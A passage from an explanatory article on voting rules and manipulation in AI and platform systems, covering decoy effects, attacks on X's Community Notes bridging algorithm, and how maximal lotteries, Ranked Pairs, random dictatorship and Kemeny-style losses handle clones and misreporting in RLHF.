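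One possible reason is that people judge a recommendation differently from an item on a shelf. *The Decoy Effect and Recommendation Systems* points out that an obviously inferior recommendation may make the system seem unreliable, and its randomized laboratory experiment found that decoys work differently when they appear as recommendations. Other consumer research suggests that the decoy effect needs options described by numbers, and weakens when people see a photo of a hotel room or taste a drink. This can't easily explain the flight result, because prices and travel times are numbers.

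Decoys could also affect the data used to train recommenders and search engines. *Decoy Effect In Search Interaction* (2024) describes an experiment by Eickhoff in which paid assessors judged how relevant documents were to a search. When two irrelevant documents appeared and one was clearly worse, the assessors tended to rate the better one as more relevant than they otherwise would. A search engine trained on these ratings would rank that document too high, even for users who never saw the decoy.

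### Counting agreement between opponents

Community Notes is a fact-checking program on the social network X, designed to make one-sided campaigns ineffective. Users propose short notes that add context to misleading posts, and other users rate each note "helpful", "somewhat helpful" or "not helpful". X publishes a note only if raters who usually disagree with each other find it helpful. Researchers call this *bridging*. Meta uses the same core algorithm.

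The algorithm starts from a standard model of collaborative filtering. It predicts user *u*'s rating of note *n*, where 1 means helpful and 0 not helpful, as

$$\hat{r}_{un} = \mu + i_u + i_n + f_u f_n$$

Here μ is a constant, *i*ᵤ is the user's general leniency and *i*ₙ is the note's helpfulness score. *f*ᵤ and *f*ₙ are the positions of the user and the note on a single scale that the algorithm infers from the ratings. This scale usually corresponds to political orientation. A film recommender would use the product *f*ᵤ*f*ₙ to find items that suit a user's taste. Community Notes uses it to separate out support that comes from taste, and publishes notes whose remaining score *i*ₙ is above 0.40.

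For a single note, this amounts to drawing a line through the ratings, with users' positions on the horizontal axis, and reading its height in the middle. Suppose left-leaning users are at −0.5 and right-leaning users at 0.5. All 90 left-leaning raters mark a partisan note "helpful", and all 10 right-leaning raters mark it "not helpful". A second note is marked "helpful" by 70 percent of each group.

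| Note | Share of "helpful" ratings | Height of the line in the middle | Score with μ = 0.17 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partisan | **90%** | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| Bridging | 70% | **0.70** | **0.53** |

X would publish only the bridging note. Recruiting another thousand left-leaning users would not help the partisan note, because their ratings would only confirm the left end of the line. The calculation leaves out differences in leniency and the real algorithm's penalties on large values.

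### Faking both sides

A user's position depends only on how they have rated other notes, so an attacker can choose it. Selvam and colleagues, four of whom work on Community Notes, tested how an attacker could do this. The attacker first has some accounts rate existing notes as left-leaning users would, and other accounts rate them as right-leaning users would. All the accounts then rate the target note as helpful, and the algorithm treats the two groups' agreement as a sign of consensus.

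In a simulation with real Community Notes data, 100 accounts each rated 100 notes and ended up spread between −0.4 and 0.4. The researchers then calculated how many recent notes an attacker could lift above the publication threshold with fewer than ten ratings:

| Note's score before the attack | Accounts between −0.4 and 0.4 | Accounts between −1 and 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Below −0.05 | 0% | 0% |
| Below 0.13 (the lowest quarter) | 0.5% | 1.0% |
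| Below 0.24 (the lower half) | 7.0% | 10.7% |
| Below 0.40 (all notes under the threshold) | 27.2% | 31.6% |

The paper's headline figure of 10.7 percent assumes positions more extreme than the simulated accounts reached, so 7 percent is the better estimate for the attack as tested. The table also shows that the attack works mainly on mediocre notes. It could not rescue notes that raters had clearly rejected.

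Selvam and colleagues estimate the cost at about $30 per note, almost all of it for ten prepaid phone numbers. That estimate excludes the ratings that give each account its position. At the paper's price of 5 cents per rating, 100 ratings for each of the ten accounts would add $50, which is still cheap for a political campaign.

The calculation covers only the core algorithm. X also looks for groups of accounts that keep rating the same notes, and rechecks scores without its most active raters. Another rule requires at least four "helpful" ratings from each side, but this hardly slows an attacker who has accounts on both. After the study, X added a check that recalculates a note's score using only the ratings X requested from contributors, and blocks publication if the two scores differ too much. If X asked 1 percent of users about each note, an attacker would need about a hundred times as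 many accounts.

The study also found that a "not helpful" rating can sometimes raise a note's score. If ten users at −0.5 rate a note helpful and one user at −1 rates it unhelpful, the line through these points slopes steeply upward, and at 0, the middle of the scale, it is higher than any real rating could be. The penalties on large values reduce this effect but don't always remove it. In social choice theory, *monotonicity* requires that extra support never hurt an option, and even simple majority rule satisfies it. *Needs More Ratings* (2026) argues more generally that manipulation of bridging systems is hard to anticipate because nobody has formally stated what these systems guarantee.

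### Blocking a note

Blocking a note may be easier than getting one published, because a note needs support from both sides and either side can withhold it, much as Nora could veto a film under least misery.

*Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (Truong, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested X's published code with simulated raters, some of whom deliberately marked helpful notes with a particular political leaning as unhelpful. When these dishonest raters made up about 20 percent of the total, they suppressed all the notes they targeted and left the others almost unaffected. When honest raters were polarized or mostly rated notes from one side, as few as 5 percent dishonest raters were enough. The algorithm ignores people whose ratings too often differ from the final verdicts, but this filter failed once there were enough dishonest raters to change the verdicts.

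The Community Notes data that Truong and colleagues used to calibrate the simulation contain about 1.15 million raters, so a campaign involving 5 percent of them would need about 58,000 accounts. The simulation therefore describes a broad partisan movement better than a small conspiracy. In the simulation, the algorithm also left 30 to 40 percent of helpful notes unpublished when all raters were honest and unpolarized, so a missing note is not in itself evidence of an attack.

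A small group can concentrate on a few posts instead. In February 2025, X's owner, Elon Musk, claimed that Community Notes were "being gamed" (Indicator, 2025). The best-documented case on the live platform involves only five accounts. According to Indicator's *Inside a pro-Conservative influence operation on Community Notes*, they worked together during the 2024 UK election to remove notes from 84 posts by Prime Minister Rishi Sunak and other Conservative accounts. They rated 97 percent of the corrective notes on these posts as unhelpful and posted their own notes saying no correction was needed, sometimes in identical words.

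Notes on these posts lost their "helpful" status more often than usual. That is consistent with a successful campaign, but other Conservative supporters could have rated the same notes down without coordinating, and some of the group's objections were correct. The case is good evidence that people try to manipulate Community Notes, but weaker evidence of how much five accounts can achieve.

### Who writes the notes

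DiResta (2026), in *Briefing*, reports that six AI accounts run by X wrote 55 percent of all notes rated helpful in September 2026. X had created the program partly to hand decisions about misinformation to its users. Human raters from different sides still have to approve each note, but they can approve only notes that someone proposes, so X has gained power over the agenda without controlling the vote.

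X's notes do not seem unusually good. About 9 percent of them are rated helpful, which is similar to other leading AI writers and below some of the most prolific human ones. X's advantage is scale, since it can run its own models and search its own posts for free. It was first to propose a note on 90 percent of the posts that another AI writer also covered.

Much of the selection happens before anyone votes. In June, X's accounts drafted about 240,000 notes, and about 3,600 were eventually rated helpful. If 9 percent of submitted notes were rated helpful that month too, X submitted about 40,000, and its software discarded five out of six drafts before any rater saw them.

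## Whether another voting rule would resist better

A better voting rule can limit how much copies, new options and false ballots affect the options on the list, but it cannot restore a note that X's software discards before anyone votes. Weighted fitting and the median-based method each fix one weakness of current training, while the rules below replace the counting method itself.

### Letting chance settle a cycle

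Maximal lotteries, which Germain Kreweras proposed in 1965, pick the winner at random when majority preferences run in a circle. The method starts from the margin of each option over each other option, which is the share of voters who prefer it minus the share who prefer the other:

$$M(x,y) = P(x \succ y) - P(y \succ x)$$

A lottery gives each option *x* a probability *p(x)*. It is maximal if an option drawn from it has an expected margin of at least zero against every option *y*. A computer can find such a lottery by solving a linear program:

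$$\max_{p,\,t}\ t \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_x p(x)M(x,y) \ge t \ \text{ for every } y, \quad \sum_x p(x) = 1, \quad p(x) \ge 0$$

Here *t* is the lottery's worst expected margin. Its best possible value is always zero, because a rival using the same lottery would tie.

The seven people who ranked three statements in the Habermas Machine example form a cycle:

| Contest | Votes |
|---|---|
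| A against B | 4–3 |
| B against C | 5–2 |
| C against A | 5–2 |

B loses to A by one vote and C beats A by three, so these margins balance if the lottery picks B three times as often as C. A beats B by one vote and C loses to B by three, so A must also be three times as likely as C. The lottery therefore gives A and B three sevenths each (43 percent) and C one seventh (14 percent). In any cycle of three options, each option's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two.

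If there is a Condorcet winner, it gets all the probability. In the 21-ballot example, C is the Condorcet winner, but it beats B by only one vote. If one labeler switched from C to B, B would get all the probability instead.

Under maximal lotteries, an exact copy shares its original's probability and leaves the other options' probabilities unchanged. Khalaf, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries*, prove that the other probabilities also stay unchanged when the added versions of an option do no better than the original against any opponent. This covers green, the slightly worse copy that let red win under the Borda count. Maximal lotteries also have the best possible worst-case distortion when each labeler makes one comparison, apart from terms that vanish as labelers become more reliable.

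Maura-Rivero and colleagues cite a theorem by Brandl and Brandt that maximal lotteries are the only rule satisfying versions of Arrow's conditions for lotteries. Independence here means that the group's comparison of two lotteries depends only on votes between the options in them. These comparisons may form a cycle, which is why Arrow's theorem does not rule out maximal lotteries. An option's probability of winning can still depend on which other options are on the list. Without C, A would be certain to win, but with C on the list, A is no likelier to win than B.

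The lottery can also change abruptly with the mix of voters. In an example from Khalaf and colleagues, English speakers prefer model 1 to model 2, model 2 to model 3, and model 1 to model 3, each by 80 to 20 percent. Spanish speakers agree on the first two comparisons but prefer model 3 to model 1 by the same margin. If 51 percent of voters are English speakers, model 1 gets all the probability. If 49 percent are, models 1 and 3 get 49.5 percent each and model 2 gets the remaining 1 percent. Someone could exploit this by recruiting a few extra voters.

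Khalaf and colleagues propose *robust lotteries*, which maximize the worst result over a range of possible voter mixes. On data from LMArena, the ordinary lottery put all its probability on Gemini 2.5 Pro, while a robust one spread it over four models. This raised the lowest win rate among language groups and slightly lowered the highest.

### Near-clones in close contests

Near-clones can change a maximal lottery even when they are almost exact copies, as Halpern and colleagues note. A small election from Delemazure (2026), in *Independence of Approximate Clones*, shows why. Suppose that 101 people rank an answer X, a paraphrase X′ and a rival Y:

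| Voters | Ranking, best to worst |
|---|---|
| 50 | X′, X, Y |
| 50 | Y, X, X′ |
| 1 | X′, Y, X |

Without X′, Y beats X by 51 to 50 and gets all the probability. When X′ is added, it beats both X and Y by 51 to 50 and gets all the probability instead. X and X′ are next to each other on 100 of the 101 ballots, but the last voter ranks Y between them, and that vote decides the election.

The same failure affects every rule that follows the majority when only two options are available. The result is defensible, since a majority does prefer X′ to Y. The example also depends on a nearly tied contest. When the original lottery is unique and the contests are not so close, a good enough copy changes the margins too little to matter much. But for any degree of similarity, some contest is close enough that the copy decides it. Under the Borda count, by contrast, even an exact copy of C could put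 B ahead of A when 60 percent of labelers preferred A.

### Training by self-play

A linear program needs a list of options, which a chatbot doesn't have. *Nash learning from human feedback*, a method that Munos and colleagues introduced in 2023, looks for the same lottery by training a language model against itself. It replaces the reward model with a preference model, which takes two answers and estimates the share of labelers who prefer the first.

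In the version that Maura-Rivero and colleagues used, each round has these steps:

1. The language model writes several answers to a prompt.
2. The preference model compares every pair of these answers.
3. Each answer's reward is its average estimated win rate against the others.
4. Reinforcement learning makes answers with high rewards more likely.

Each round is therefore a small Borda count in which the opponents are the model's own current answers, so the rewards change as the model does. In the seven-person cycle, a model that mostly writes A gets a higher reward for C, which beats A. Once C is common, B does better, and once B is common, A does. The average of the models from all rounds approaches the maximal lottery, but the last model alone might favor whichever answer was ahead when training stopped. The algorithm therefore returns a mixture of all these models.

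Maura-Rivero and colleagues tested this on Gemma 2 2B, a small open language model, using one prompt that asked for its favorite color. They generated 2,048 comparisons from invented populations. With the five voters from the red, green and blue example, standard RLHF made the model answer red almost every time, while self-play made it answer blue, the majority's favorite. When they removed green, both methods led to blue. When the preferences formed a three-way cycle, self-play produced each color about a third of the time, and RLHF converged on one.

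The experiment confirms that self-play can reach the right lottery when there are three possible answers and theory already predicts the result. It provides little evidence about ordinary text. The researchers looked up the win rates in the data instead of training a preference model, and made a tenth of each batch cover all three colors evenly. A real preference model would have to judge texts it had never seen, and could favor an answer because of its position in the pair. The researchers also did not test clones or near-clones.

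With open-ended text, one answer is unlikely to beat every other possible answer. Maura-Rivero and colleagues reply that it is enough to stay within the *Smith set*, the smallest set of options whose members all beat every option outside it. This guarantee is weak when majority votes can lead from any option to any other, as in McKelvey's model, because the Smith set then contains every option. Maximal lotteries are more selective, because they give no probability to an answer that does worse than some other answer against every opponent.

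*Approximately Dominating Sets in Elections* (2025) proves that a lottery over a fixed number of answers can come close to a maximal lottery, however long the full list is, though someone still has to find those answers.

### Ranked Pairs, step by step

Some applications need a single winner and can't leave the choice to chance. Ranked Pairs and the Schulze method always elect a Condorcet winner if there is one, and neither is affected by exact clones. Ranked Pairs accepts the majority results from the widest margin to the narrowest, skipping any that would complete a cycle.

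Here is an election with 2,000 voters, which follows a construction by Delemazure:

| Contest | Margin in votes | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| W beats X | 1,980 | Accept |
| X beats Y | 12 | Accept |
| Y beats W | 8 | Skip, because W is above X and X is above Y |
| W beats Z | 4 | Accept |
| Z beats X | 2 | Accept |
| Y against Z | 0 | No result to accept |

The final ranking is W, Z, X, Y. W and X are near-clones, ranked next to each other on all but 13 of the 2,000 ballots, but W wins only because X is in the race. If X is removed, Y wins. If W is removed, Z wins rather than X. The Schulze method gives the same results. Here too, every contest except the one between the near-clones is nearly tied.

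Both methods resist the simplest lie that works under the Borda count. In the five-labeler example, three people rank A first, so A beats every other answer whatever the other two say. With a smaller lead, lying can still work. Suppose that the seven people honestly hold these preferences:

| People | Honest ranking | Reported ranking |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | A, B, C | A, B, C |
| 3 | B, A, C | B, C, A |
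| 2 | C, A, B | C, A, B |

On the honest ballots, A beats B 4 to 3 and C 5 to 2. When B's three supporters rank A last, they create the earlier cycle. Ranked Pairs accepts that B beats C and C beats A, skips A's narrow win over B, and elects B. The Schulze method also elects B. Under the Borda count, two dishonest voters would have been enough to elect B.

The lie can also benefit the liars under a maximal lottery, but it is riskier. If everyone votes honestly, A is certain to win. The lie changes the chances to 43 percent each for A and B and 14 percent for C, the answer the liars like least. They gain on average only if they prefer B to A more than a third as strongly as they prefer A to C.

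Unlike the Borda count, these rules are not affected by how often labelers compare each pair, as long as the developer records each contest's result as a share of the votes. Extra comparisons only make that share more accurate. Missing pairs can still affect the outcome. If nobody compares C with A in the earlier three-labeler cycle, Ranked Pairs puts A first, as the fitted reward model did.

### When the options are unlimited text

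Ranked Pairs and the Schulze method need a result for every pair of answers. A list of 1,000 answers has 499,500 pairs, and one more answer adds 1,000. Neither method scores an answer that nobody has ranked, so neither can simply replace a reward model.

The Habermas Machine avoids the problem by holding elections on short lists. According to *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (2026), it holds four elections on predicted rankings, each with 16 drafts, and the actual members then vote on the four winners in a second Schulze election.

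If the predictions are right, a statement that beats all the others wins both rounds. But when there is a cycle, the result can depend on how the statements are divided into batches. In the seven-person cycle, Schulze elects B if all three statements compete together. If A and B are in one batch and C is in another, A beats B and then loses to C, so C wins.

*Habermolt* (2026) describes a related system in which AI agents represent the participants. An agent can add its own statement if an important position is missing, and all the agents then rank the whole list. A central drafting model therefore no longer controls which statements are ranked, but any agent could try to change the winner by adding a statement that creates a cycle.

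### Drawing one voter at random

A *random dictatorship* draws one voter at random and picks that person's favorite option. Nobody can gain by lying, because your ballot matters only if it is drawn, and then naming your true favorite gets you the best result. In 1977 Allan Gibbard proved that, with three or more options and no restriction on voters' preferences, this is the only kind of strategyproof rule that elects the option everyone ranks first whenever there is one. The draw may favor some voters over others, but its odds can't depend on the ballots.

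The rule also resists cloning. A voter whose favorite was X will choose X or one of its clones, so their combined probability of winning stays the same. With near-clones, that probability can change by no more than the share of voters who rank another option between them. In the election with 101 voters, adding X′ raises the combined probability of X and X′ from 49.5 to 50.5 percent, whereas under a maximal lottery it rises from zero to 100 percent. Delemazure suggests looking for randomized rules with a guarantee of this kind, and random dictatorship is one.

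If the drawn voter's whole ranking becomes the group's ranking, Arrow's independence condition also holds, because his theorem allows dictatorships. Drawing the dictator at random gives every voter an equal chance of deciding, but each result still reflects one person's opinion.

That makes the rule bad at compromise. In the 21-ballot example, A is the most likely winner, at 38 percent, although 13 of the 21 labelers put it last. A second choice that everyone likes cannot win if nobody ranks it first, as in the earlier example with ten labelers.

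Gibbard's theorem rules out fewer voting rules when preferences have a known structure. For systems that choose between two given options at a time, Wojtowicz and colleagues show that a separate majority vote on each pair is also strategyproof if each person's utility is a weighted sum of features. This result does not apply to a chatbot that has to choose among many answers at once.

A random dictatorship also requires knowing each labeler's favorite answer, which is hard to find through pairwise comparisons when the number of possible answers is unlimited. A developer could instead ask people to write their ideal answers and train a model to imitate them. Maura-Rivero and colleagues suggest that language models already resemble random dictatorships before RLHF, since they produce text in proportion to what people have written. On this view, people who write more have more votes. The analogy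 is loose, because what people write is often not the answer they would most like a chatbot to give.

### Changing the training loss

Developers could instead keep the reward model and change how they fit it. An and Du describe loss functions, the penalties that training minimizes, as implicit voting rules. They apply this idea with Nakshbandi in *Differential Voting* (2026), which proposes two new losses.

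One of them, Soft Kemeny, is based on the Kemeny rule, which chooses the ranking that contradicts the fewest pairwise votes. If *d* is the preferred answer's score minus the rejected answer's, the penalty is

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{d/\tau}}$$

When the constant τ is small, this is close to 1 for every vote that the scores contradict and close to 0 for every other vote. The standard penalty has no such ceiling. With τ set to 1, the two compare as follows:

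| Rejected answer's lead | Standard penalty | Soft Kemeny penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 4 points | 4.02 | 0.98 |
| 8 points | 8.00 | 1.00 |

For the 21 ballots, the Kemeny ranking is C, B, D, A, which agrees with the majority on every pair. As long as majority preferences contain no cycle and each answer can have its own score, this result doesn't depend on how often labelers compare each pair. Dropping D would no longer change which of B and C ranks higher. If there is a cycle, the rule has to contradict some majority, and pairs that labelers compare more often count for more.

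The ceiling on the Soft Kemeny penalty makes training harder. Once the rejected answer leads by eight points, the penalty's slope is about 0.0003, compared with nearly 1 for the standard penalty. Training therefore barely corrects the scores that are most wrong, and may get stuck.

The other loss, Soft Copeland, is supposed to reproduce the Copeland rule by counting contests won. The proof is weaker than it sounds, because it counts the options that the fitted scores place below a given one, not the contests that option won among the voters. If the penalty becomes a sharp step and the extra term penalizing large gaps becomes negligible, minimizing the loss means contradicting as few votes as possible, which is again Kemeny's rule. Copeland and Kemeny choose the same winner if there is a Condorcet winner but can differ in a cycle.

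In tests with five, seven and nine options, An and colleagues found that Soft Kemeny always put the Condorcet winner first when labelers had different hidden criteria. Soft Copeland did so when the majorities were stable, and standard fitting often didn't. The preferences were synthetic and every option had its own score, so the tests don't show whether Soft Kemeny or Soft Copeland would work in a reward model that has to generalize. Hollender and Kraiczy found that standard fitting can reverse a unanimous preference in such a model.

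Both losses still violate Arrow's independence. Clones can also change the result in a cycle, since *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (Lanctot, Larson and colleagues, 2023) does not list Kemeny among the clone-proof rules. Voters can still gain by lying. The false ballots of B's three supporters would make B win under Kemeny too, because the ranking B, C, A contradicts only eight pairwise votes, while every other ranking contradicts at least ten.

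### The case for keeping the Borda count

The Borda count is easy to explain and needs only one score per option. It is also consistent, meaning that if two separate groups of voters both elect A, A also wins when they vote together. Lanctot and colleagues point out that no rule without chance can guarantee this and also always elect a Condorcet winner when there is one. Ranked Pairs and Schulze always elect a Condorcet winner, so they are not consistent. Maximal lotteries, which use chance, satisfy both.

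The Borda count also tolerates errors in predicted votes, which is one reason for its use at 412 Food Rescue. Kahng, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Statistical Foundations of Virtual Democracy*, proved this under a standard model of random prediction errors. Rules that follow pairwise majorities have no comparable protection.

The difference arises because a system is more likely to reverse two options that a person ranks close together. Suppose that 52 percent of voters rank X just above Y, and 48 percent rank Y first and X last out of ten options. If the system reverses 20 percent of the close rankings and 1 percent of the distant ones, it predicts that only 42 percent prefer X. The predicted majority is wrong, and adding voters makes this error more certain. The Borda count puts Y first under both the true and the predicted rankings. If errors were equally likely for every pair, they would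 shrink all margins in the same proportion and leave the majorities and the maximal lottery unchanged.

This argument applies to the Habermas Machine's first election, which relies on predicted rankings (*Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?*, 2026). But the machine's drafts are often similar, and adding similar candidates can change the winner under Borda, so replacing Schulze with Borda would replace one risk with another.

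Another argument for Borda is that its failures might be rare in practice. Delemazure tested this on real rankings, including 2,581 small elections from the Habermas Machine experiments, each with five voters and four statements. Exact clones appeared in 36.5 percent of these elections, compared with 17.3 percent when the rankings were random. The table shows how often removing an option left the result unchanged:

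| Data | Rule | Removing either of two near-clones | Removing any losing option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Habermas Machine | Borda | 71% | 78% |
| Habermas Machine | Ranked Pairs | 83% | 95% |
| Scottish local elections | Borda | 84% | 84% |
| Scottish local elections | Ranked Pairs | 94% | 98% |
| Figure skating | Borda | 100% | 96% |
| Figure skating | Ranked Pairs | 100% | 100% |

The near-clones were ranked next to each other on at least 80 percent of ballots, but not on all. The last column shows the share of elections in which no losing option affected the outcome.

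By this measure, Borda's failures were rare only in figure skating, where the judges mostly agreed. In more than a fifth of the Habermas Machine elections, removing some losing statement would have changed the result. That figure probably overstates the problem, because Delemazure also counts changes to the set of options tied for first place, and ties are common with five voters. But nobody chose these options to exploit the Borda count. Ranked Pairs did clearly better on two of the three datasets, even though its guarantee doesn't cover near-clones.

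However, Ranked Pairs had complete ballots here. In the eight-agent simulation from *Active Evaluation of General Agents*, which used a limited number of noisy comparisons, Ranked Pairs and maximal lotteries made more errors than Elo, with and without clones. A developer with few labels per pair therefore has a better reason to keep a Borda-like fit than one who can ask everyone to rank a short list.

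### How the rules compare

The table assumes that the voters' preferences are known exactly. How clones affect a language model trained by Nash learning on ordinary text is unknown.

| Rule | Arrow's independence | Exact clones | Near-clones | Comparison distribution | Misreporting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Borda count | Fails | Can change the winner | Can change the winner | Can change the winner | Can pay |
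| Maximal lottery | Holds for comparing lotteries, not for the probabilities | No effect on other options | Can decide close contests | Matters if pairs are missing | Can pay, with a risk |
| Ranked Pairs and Schulze | Fails | No effect on other options | Can decide close contests | Matters if pairs are missing | Can pay |
| Random dictatorship | Holds if the drawn voter's whole ranking is used | No effect on other options | Effect limited by the share of ballots that separate them | Not applicable, since it uses favorites | Never pays |
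| Kemeny | Fails | Can change the winner in a cycle | Can change the winner | Can change the winner in a cycle | Can pay |
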